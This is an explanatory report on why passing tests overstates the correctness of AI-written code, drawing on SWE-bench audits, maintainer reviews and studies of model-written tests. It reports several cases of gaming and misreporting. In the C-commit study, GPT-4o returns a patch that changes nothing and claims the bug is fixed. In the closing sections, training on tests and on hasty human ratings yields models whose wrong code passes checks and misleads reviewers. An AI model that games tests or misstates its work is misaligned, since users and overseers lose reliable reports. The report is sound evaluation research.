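Wang and colleagues wrote a new comparison for every patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to the benchmark itself, so that they also apply to later patches. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found where new tests belonged in each project and wrote them. Whenever an accepted patch and the human fix gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers read both and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

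One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, another charting library, handle missing values. The function takes a column of x values and a column of y values. A patch from an IBM assistant deletes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then have different lengths. The patch passes the original test, where x and y values are missing from the same rows, because the columns still have equal lengths. It fails UTBoost's new test, where only one x value is missing.

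Yu and colleagues found tests this weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 accepted patches that assistants had submitted for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks that is easier to run, 23 tasks had tests this weak, and 170 of the 599 accepted patches for them (28.4%) were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the grading software. SWE-bench reads a log to determine which tests passed, but its log parser made errors when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. After correcting the parser, they had to change the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and 79 accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified became failures.

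In December 2024, the two leading assistants on SWE-bench Verified were Amazon's, at 55%, and devlo's, at 54.2%. With both corrections, they tied at 53.6%.

### SWE-ABS and the numeric password

*UTBoost*'s first author, Boxi Yu, later co-led *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. This larger study used a harsher method and collected all 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 assistants that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025.

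The first steps resemble earlier methods. GPT-5 wrote new tests for each task, using the issue, the human fix and the original tests. It then loosened any test that depended on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A coverage tool listed lines related to the fix that no test had run, and GPT-5 wrote tests for those.

In the next stage, GPT-5 altered the human fix to make wrong versions that still passed the original tests, then wrote tests to reject them. For example, one issue in Astropy, a library for astronomers, was a request for a file reader to treat capital and small letters alike. One faulty version accepted "NO" and "no" as the marker for missing data, but not "No". It passed because the original tests had tried only the first two spellings.

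The planted faults contributed much more than the coverage stage. GPT-5's first batch of tests made at least one accepted patch fail in 190 of the 500 tasks. The coverage stage raised that to 198, and the planted faults raised it to 251.

The example that Yu and colleagues work through in most detail comes from Django. An issue asked for a change in the way Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. Django was to pass the password in an environment variable, which is a named piece of text that one program hands to another when starting it. Python's function for starting programs accepts only text there. The human fix therefore converts the password to text first:

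```
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch could pass without calling `str()` to convert it. Twenty-five accepted patches left out that call, including one from the leading assistant. The new test uses the number 123456 as the password, and those 25 patches fail it while the human fix passes. A user would encounter this bug only after entering a numeric password in the settings without quotation marks.

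The augmented suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches, or 19.78%. The top assistant, which combined ByteDance's TRAE software with its Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, took first place even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. All 30 assistants changed rank. The original ranking was fragile because only 8.4 points separated first place from thirtieth.

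### Why the rates differ

The headline figures from these studies run from under 8% to nearly 30%, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Accepted programs | Added tests | Check on the failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4's answers to 145 short problems | About 750 per problem | Team rewrote the reference programs | 14% failed |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches from three assistants | Each project's other tests, then tests by GPT-4o-mini | Authors read 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently | 7.8% failed the projects' tests, 29.6% behaved differently, about 11% wrong by estimate |
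| *UTBoost* | 584 patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | Tests by GPT-4o | Two authors read the differences | 15.7% failed |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 patches from 30 assistants | Tests by GPT-5, many aimed at planted faults | Authors inspected the new tests for every task | 19.8% failed |

The 15.7% isn't directly comparable to the 19.8%, because it leaves out all the tasks in which UTBoost found nothing wrong with the tests. The SWE-ABS study compares the two sets of added tests on the same 11,041 patches. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of them, just under 1%, while the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184, about 20 times as many. A low rate of newly found errors may therefore mean only that the added tests were weak too.

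Results also depend on which patches are tested. UTBoost could write tests only for tasks that some assistant had solved by December 2024, about four-fifths of SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 30 assistants in the later study had solved 70% to 79% of the tasks, so some of their patches were for issues that earlier assistants had not solved.

### Wrong, or only different

The 19.8% figure would be the share of wrong patches if every added test were fair, but some were not. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, the tests required details of the human fix that the issue never mentioned. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The human fix prevents the crash and also shortens the displayed data to 42 characters. A new test allowed at most 42 characters, so it rejected patches that fixed the crash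 but displayed more.

Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for the 53 tasks with unfair tests before calculating their main results. Leaving out those tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the accepted patches. The 10.6% that they report as a "false-negative rate" is the share of tasks with unfair tests (53 of 500), not the share of rejected patches that were acceptable.

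Two authors read 100 of the rejected patches, but they did so to sort the errors by type. They attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories. Yu and colleagues' conference slides give 46 and 29 for the two main categories. Neither version has a category for patches that turned out to be correct. Wang and colleagues, who did allow for that possibility, left two-thirds of their cases undecided. They might well have left the 25 password patches undecided too, since the issue as quoted in the SWE-ABS paper doesn't mention numeric passwords.

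The evidence best supports an error rate between a tenth and a fifth for accepted patches from assistants of 2024 and 2025. The lower figure includes only errors that a reviewer could establish from the issue and the code, and the higher one depends on GPT-5's tests being fair after correction. Neither figure is a strict limit, because wrong patches may also have passed the added tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has taken another approach by asking the people who maintain the software whether they would accept a patch.

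Reviewers of SWE-bench had to guess what the issue's author wanted. Someone who asks an assistant for a personal tool can decide such questions themselves, such as whether a reloaded chart should have a working drawing surface, if they notice the question.

### Where these benchmarks stand in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is much less trusted than it was. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026), a blog post from July, describes how OpenAI gave it up in February and withdrew its recommendation of the harder SWE-bench Pro five months later, after audits of the tasks and tests in both. The official scores are still in use, for example in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), a paper on making such evaluations cheaper, which uses the pass rates of 107 submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

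The tests in SWE-bench Pro were not stronger, although its tasks are harder and the best assistant then passed only 45.89%. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 of these tasks. In 97 of them (64.7%), at least one accepted patch failed the new tests, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average. The proportion on SWE-bench Verified was lower, at 50.2%, but the two samples aren't quite comparable. Yu and colleagues drew the 150 only from tasks that some assistant had already solved, and a task with no accepted patches cannot show a false acceptance.

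Replacements have started to appear. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which looks for tests that demand more than the task states, already cites a further version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) grades test suites instead of patches. It has 619 tasks, each with patches from many assistants, and a good suite must accept the correct patches and reject the wrong ones. Results for suites written by 12 current assistants showed that a suite can reject wrong patches well and still be unreliable overall.

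These results don't include a false acceptance rate for the newest models. The most recent model among the 30 assistants in the SWE-ABS study was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

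## What reviewers found in code that passed, and where tests reject correct code

Additional tests can catch only mistakes that change how a program behaves. Project maintainers also read the patch itself and know what the rest of the software requires of it. Their reviews show some of what a pass rate misses, though a maintainer may also reject a patch that works.

### Maintainers judge patches that passed

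In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The other 31 appear to be patches that had failed, included as a side check.

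The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, though the style may sometimes have revealed it. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI because projects normally require them.

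METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers now accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much reviewers differ. But they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of these rejections probably concerned finishing touches.

To allow for this, METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as 100%. If a model's patches pass the tests on 58 out of 100 issues and maintainers accept 23 of them, the raw gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, which reduces the gap to 24 points. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

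These numbers are close to the real averages. METR reports a raw gap of 34.9 points between the pass rate and the acceptance rate, and an adjusted gap of 24.2 points. Together, the gaps imply rates of about 58% and 23%. Maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that had passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human patches. After the adjustment, maintainers would still reject a little over 40% of the passing AI patches, which METR describes as "roughly half".

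The adjustment assumes that reviewers wrongly turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones, which nobody has checked. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, some of that variation may come from some reviewers being stricter than others.

### Wrong or badly written

A rejection doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. METR asked the maintainers for their main reason and offered three:

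- The patch fails at its core function, because it does not resolve the issue or has bugs.
- The patch breaks other code in the project.
- The patch is poor in quality, for example because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two are false acceptances by the tests, but the third is not, because a clumsy patch can return the right result on every input. For someone who wants a working tip calculator, only the first two matter at first. Poor quality matters later, if it makes the program harder for a person or an assistant to change.

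Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

For METR's second measure, the maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from finishing touches. Counting every patch above 80% as a success cut the raw gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from patches that reviewers considered nearly ready. The rest needed more work, but that could still have been work on quality, so the remaining 24-point gap is not an estimate of how many passing patches were wrong.

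METR cautions that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The test score rose about 10 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappears when only the leading model of each period is included. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models might do better or worse.

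### Old tests and new changes

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, examined only whether the code was correct. They took 212 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from eight projects written in C, including FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and wolfSSL, an encryption library. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. Each commit changed a single function, and the typical bug fix was four lines long. Three models wrote their own version of each change from the file and the original commit message. Two PhD students independently compared every result with the human version and traced what it would do on inputs that had triggered the bug. They agreed on every patch.

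Test suites were available for 157 of the commits, in seven of the projects. The table compares the number of patches that passed with the number that the students judged correct in those projects.

| Model | Patches that passed the project's tests | Patches judged correct | Passing patches that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | at least 64 (52%) |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 84 | 30 | at least 54 (64%) |
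| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 77 | 43 | at least 34 (44%) |

The last column is a minimum because some of the correct patches were for commits without a usable test suite. In the most extreme case, FFmpeg, all 56 of GPT-4o's patches that could be tested passed, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong.

This is because many of these commits came without new tests. The old tests check that the program still does what it did before, so a patch that changes nothing passes them. GPT-4o returned 15 such patches. One, for a crash in a data-structure library, came with a confident statement that the bug was fixed. Other patches fixed only some of the places that needed fixing. For example, one program failed to release memory at two points, and GPT-4o fixed only one.

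SWE-bench guards against empty patches by requiring at least one test to go from failing to passing. A user who asks an assistant to fix a bug can apply the same rule by hand, by reproducing the bug before the fix and repeating those steps afterward. If the assistant reports only that all existing tests pass, it may not have changed anything.

These error rates don't carry over to current assistants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models are small enough to run on a laptop, and all three had one attempt without seeing test results. But the weakness is in the test suites, and a better model's code would be checked with the same suites.

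### Requirements that reviewers add

Some review comments raise problems other than the reported fault or the style of the code. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor added a requested feature by changing a format that other programs rely on. The feature worked, but a reviewer pointed out that the change would break those programs and suggested an extra setting instead.

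He and colleagues turned requirements like this into tests. They collected review comments from well-known Python projects, discarding any about formatting, naming or documentation. For each task, they had an AI agent plant a bug in a project where the same requirement would make sense, and write two tests. In one task, a program that silently accepts a type of data it can't save should instead stop with an error. The functional test checks that an error appears, and the constraint test checks that the error message names the type of data. Each task includes two sample patches, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both. These show that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it is possible to do both.

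The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 projects. Four models attempted all of them, with the extra requirement stated explicitly. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. The rate was 30% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and 54% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest.

These failures are closer to wrong code than to badly written code, because the models were told the requirement in plain words. Requirements to fix a problem everywhere it occurs, not only in the reported case, were among the harder ones. GPT-5.5 fixed the reported case in 87% of such tasks, but 37% of those fixes did no more than the functional test required. The tasks are partly artificial because the bugs were planted, and each model had only one run per task. The 34% figure comes from tasks built around an easily missed requirement, which ordinary requests may not contain.

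Stating the requirement helped the models meet it. When He and colleagues left it out in a second run, the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that broke it rose from 30% to 45%. Across all four models, 423 patches passed both tests with the requirement and 360 without it. But the models passed slightly fewer functional tests when given the requirement, with a drop of 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

In the second run, GPT-5.5 wrote 229 patches that fixed the reported bug, but 104 of them failed a test that checked for something nobody had asked for. If the issue is the whole specification, those 104 are false rejections.

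### Tests that fit only one fix

SWE-bench takes its tests from the human patch, so they can unintentionally reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3, OpenAI's 2025 model, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

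Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of one particular solution; OpenAI calls these narrow tests. In 26, the tests checked functions that the task description never mentioned; OpenAI calls these wide tests. The other seven had various problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject correct code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The programmer who added this feature put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports by name in its first lines. The issue doesn't mention that name, so an assistant may call its function something else. Python then stops with an error at the import and runs none of the tests in the file, even if the assistant's diagrams are correct.

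The wide tests usually come from patches that made several changes at once. One SymPy patch resolved three issues with the same function, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Sometimes a test unfairly rejects code over a single value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a Django task in which a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the person typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

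Loading a function by its name or recording whichever value the patch returns does no harm in a test that only confirms the programmer's own patch. The test becomes unfair when a benchmark applies it to other people's patches, because correct fixes vary. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developers' own, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

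#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

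This figure includes overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an unfinished patch. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' reviews gave 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a case from the OpenLibrary project in which a program that followed the instructions failed because the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

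The audit didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, suggests that it is. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, 66% in total, although the repairs covered several kinds of defect and some may have been minor.

### One in 27 or three in five

METR also looked for false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the SWE-bench tests, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI measured something different on a different sample, so its 59.4% does not necessarily contradict METR's result. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* adds a third sample, which helps to connect the two.

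| | OpenAI | METR | *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 138 that o3 often failed | 27 from three projects, not chosen at random | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified |
| Question | Are the tests or the description flawed? | Would a maintainer accept this failed patch? | Could the tests reject a reasonable fix, and do failed patches pass once the tests are looser? |
| Who judged | Engineers | Maintainers | Two AI models, then rerun tests |
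| Result | 59.4% of tasks | 1 of 27 issues | 23% of tasks, and up to 61% of the failed patches retested on them |

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI reviewed tasks that models kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reports 59.4%, the flawed share of the reviewed tasks, as the share of all tasks. Flagged tasks were also concentrated among the hardest ones in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, where AI judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least nine in ten had solved.

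OpenAI and METR also asked different questions. A flawed test can still reject a bad patch. If an assistant misunderstands the pylint issue and produces no types in the diagram, it fails the unfair test, but a maintainer would reject its patch too. OpenAI would count that task as flawed, while METR would count the rejection as right. METR's reviewers also applied a stricter standard, since they turned down a third of the human patches. If a test rejected a patch that worked but was badly written, OpenAI's engineers might have considered that a false rejection, even though METR's maintainers might have agreed with it.

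Finally, METR's sample is small, at 27 issues. Even if the issues had been selected at random, finding one case among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 16%. METR notes that the patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not deliberately random.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* used an AI model to loosen the tests on flagged tasks without changing what the issue required, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. That figure is an upper limit, because a looser test also lets some wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those the researchers read missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its edits are not independent confirmation.

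Even so, the result suggests that false rejections make up a larger share of failures as assistants improve. The 30 best submissions solved 88% of the unflagged tasks but 31% of the flagged ones, so nearly two-thirds of their failures were on flagged tasks. Up to about a third of all their failures may have been acceptable patches. Weaker assistants fail many more tasks through their own mistakes, and METR's five models included some from 2024 and early 2025.

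This matters for METR's main result, because METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Correcting for the one false rejection in 27 cases hardly changed its figures. A higher rate of false rejections would narrow the 24-point gap, though probably not close it. Loosening the tests would raise the best submissions' scores by at most 12 points, and the extra patches would still need approval from maintainers, who accepted only about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed.

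## When the tests depend on the code, or the code is trained on the tests

The benchmarks described so far take their expected answers from a person or a reference program, so a wrong program has a fair chance of failing. A passed test is weaker evidence when its expected answer depends on the program being tested, which can happen when an assistant writes code and then writes tests for it. The code can also depend on the tests, because developers train the models behind assistants by rewarding code that passes tests. A model can then get better at passing tests without getting better at the task.

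### The same misreading in the code and the test

Suppose the treasurer of a theatre club asks an assistant for a function that prices group bookings, with "10% off each ticket after the first five". She means that the sixth ticket and any later ones cost 10% less. The assistant takes her to mean that anyone who buys more than five tickets gets 10% off the whole order, and writes:

```
def total(tickets, price):
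    if tickets > 5:
        return tickets * price * 0.9
    return tickets * price
```

She then asks for tests, and the assistant writes two:

```
assert total(5, 10) == 50
assert total(8, 10) == 72
```

An `assert` line stops the program with an error unless the statement after it is true. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But the treasurer would charge 50 dollars for the first five tickets and 9 dollars for each of the other three, a total of 77 dollars, not 72. The assistant based both the function and the expected answer on the same reading of her request, so the match shows only that it was consistent.

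A correct function would fail this suite. If the treasurer notices the mistake and asks for a fix, the new function returns 77 and fails the second test. An assistant told to keep all the tests passing might then put the mistake back.

Tests like these can still catch an accidental change later, which programmers call regression testing.

The treasurer can find the mistake without reading code. She can ask the assistant to list its tests as plain sentences, read that eight tickets at 10 dollars cost 72 dollars, and calculate the price herself.

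### Tests written from wrong programs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how often a model shown a wrong program writes tests that the program passes. They collected 470 short Python problems, each with a correct program and a wrong one that an AI model had written. Eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote one set of tests from the correct program alone and another from the wrong program alone. The wrong programs passed 34.8% of the tests written from wrong code and 26.3% of those written from correct code.

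Many of these passes are harmless, because a wrong program gives the right answer on some inputs, so the 8.5-point difference better measures how much the wrong code influenced the tests. The effect is larger for whole test suites, which are what an assistant is describing when it tells a user that everything passed. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the wrong program passed every test on 17.5% of problems when the models had seen correct code, and on 29.5% when they had seen the wrong code.

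Adding the task description didn't remove the code's influence on the tests. The models' tests agreed with the correct program 73.9% of the time when the models saw the description and that program, 47.1% when they saw the description and a wrong program, and about 72% when they saw only the description. When GPT-4 had the description and still wrote a bad test, the fault was in the expected answer rather than the input in at least about 97% of cases.

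In the experiment, wrong code from another source lowered the accuracy of a model's tests by 17.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 points for the model's own wrong code, though the results varied a lot between models. This suggests that the trouble doesn't come from one model writing both the code and the tests. Asking a second assistant to write the tests may therefore achieve little if that assistant reads the same code first.

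### Coding before testing, in 2026

Those eleven models are now outdated, but newer ones show the same weakness. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis imitated the way people use assistants. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. The researchers discarded the correct programs and those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each problem, they kept the remaining program that was hardest to detect as wrong. They placed this program in a conversation as the model's own reply to the request, then asked the model for tests. For comparison, the same model wrote tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description.

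A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 points.

Tests that a model wrote from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a model's answers: having it summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise its own tests. With all three, the tests were still 13 to 16 points worse than those written from the description.

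Neither the number of tests nor their line coverage showed which suites were better at detecting faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work and 4,374 from the description, but the larger set detected fewer faults. The suites ran more than 90% of the program's lines in all but one combination of model and method. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, yet they detected more faults, presumably because their expected answers were more often right. This agrees with what Hamidi and colleagues found when they hid the code from the test writer, although the two studies share an author and use similar models.

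Both rates are low. If 80% of an assistant's programs are correct and correct programs always pass, passing a suite that catches 14% of the wrong ones raises the chance that a program is correct from 80% to 82%. Passing a suite that catches 25% raises it to 84%. The 14% and 25% rates apply only to hard faults in short programs, because the researchers removed the easy faults, and both kinds of suite would catch more of those.

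### What writing the tests first changes

A test written before the code can't copy the code's mistakes. A user can get some of this benefit by pasting the original request into a new conversation and asking for tests there. The request doesn't have to be polished. When Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their experiment on one benchmark with deliberately vague descriptions, tests written from those descriptions still had a fault detection rate 11 to 14 points higher than tests written with the code in view.

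A fresh conversation doesn't help if the request itself is misleading, because the model could misread "10% off each ticket after the first five" the same way in both conversations. The safest source of expected answers is a person who knows what the program is for. If the treasurer had written down "eight tickets at 10 dollars, 77 dollars" before making her request, the assistant's function would have failed on its first run. Including that example in the request might have prevented the mistake, but she would then have needed a different example for the check.

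### Independent tests that miss half the faults

A test suite can check too little even when its expected answers are right and independent of the code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) measured this on whole programs rather than single functions. The benchmark contains 165 open-source programs run by typing commands, such as tools for searching text or managing files. An assistant receives a written specification, typically of more than 5,000 words, and must write a complete test suite without seeing the program.

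The researchers then run the suite on the correct program and on faulty copies of it, 74 per program on average. Each copy breaks only one requirement in the specification. The researchers ignore any test that fails on the correct program, since it would also "catch" every faulty copy, and count how many copies fail at least one of the remaining tests. This is a mutation score with faults chosen to match written requirements. Separately, each assistant builds the program from the same specification, and the researchers run the benchmark's own tests on it.

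| Model | Planted faults that its tests caught | Share of its tests that accept the correct program | Benchmark's tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

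Nearly all the tests written by the best models were correct, but they still missed about half of the faults. One faulty copy came from ast-grep, a tool that searches program code. Its search command should accept several files at once, but the faulty copy ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault with a test that used two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one. Another program had to produce a set-up script for Elvish, a command shell, but the faulty copy produced one for a different shell. Claude Opus 5's tests requested the Elvish script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

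Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while writing its tests raised the share of valid tests to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so an unclear specification doesn't explain the misses. Small test suites explain some of them, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the benchmark's own suites contain. More effort also helped, but Claude Opus 5 took 37 minutes and cost 10.56 dollars per program, compared with 12 minutes and 2.18 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Pooling the suites of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of faults caught to only 59%, from 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone on the same count.

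The faults in TestSuiteBench are unusually narrow. For 73% of them, only one of the benchmark's own tests, out of several hundred for a typical program, catches the fault, whereas an ordinary bug may break several things at once and be easier to find. The specifications, however, are far more helpful than most. When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those programs dropped from 25.5% to 4.0%. A user who describes an app in two sentences gives an assistant even less to test against.

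If the tests are written first and the assistant can see them while it writes the code, it may revise the program until those particular tests pass.

### Rewarding code that passes

Developers now build the same pressure into models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from a test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on such rewards, describes a suite's pass or fail result as the signal the field widely regards as most reliable, but explains that training reinforces wrong code when the tests accept it (a false acceptance) and penalises correct code when they reject it. The paper treats reward hacking, in which a model's output passes the tests without solving the task, as a special case of false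 acceptance.

How strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct depends on which wrong programs the model tends to write, and training on tests changes that. If training rewards every program that passes a weak test, the model's remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones the test misses. The test then distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones less well than before, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

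### Ten students with ten minutes per program

A person's quick check can lose value in the same way. Developers also train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters check code hastily, training favours code that passes a hasty check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people who could program.

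Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small, openly available model, and taught it to imitate reference programs for APPS, a benchmark of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, their reviewers often judged programs using simple tests they made up themselves, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. No collection of human verdicts on code was large enough to train on directly, so they simulated a reviewer by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. They ranked a test as simpler if more of the original model's programs could pass it.

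Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training, on 250 randomly chosen problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. No student saw the same problem twice. They rated their confidence that each program was correct from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its APPS tests.

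After the training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The students misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they accepted 47.9% of the trained version's programs and 29.6% of the original's.

The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student tried, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five. In one example, a program from the trained model passed all of the students' tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests for its problem. The original model's program for that problem was also wrong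 and passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was easier to reject.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The students were skilled reviewers, but they couldn't easily find the mistakes by reading the code. They depended more on running it, as someone who can't read code would have to.

If half of the programs were correct and the students approved all the correct ones, an approved program would have had a 77% chance of being correct before the training and a 68% chance after it.

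#### Why two simple tests could stand in for a person

Wen and colleagues compared the simulated reviewer with the real ones using correlations, where 1 means that two sets of verdicts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a student's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students. Actual correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of 0.49 with a student's verdict.

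The match is unsurprising because the students checked programs in much the same way as the rule, by trying a couple of easy inputs and seeing whether the answers were right. A model that learns to satisfy the rule therefore also learns to satisfy the students, even though it never saw their tests in training. The reward failed to penalise mistakes that show up on harder inputs, but nothing in it favoured misleading anybody.

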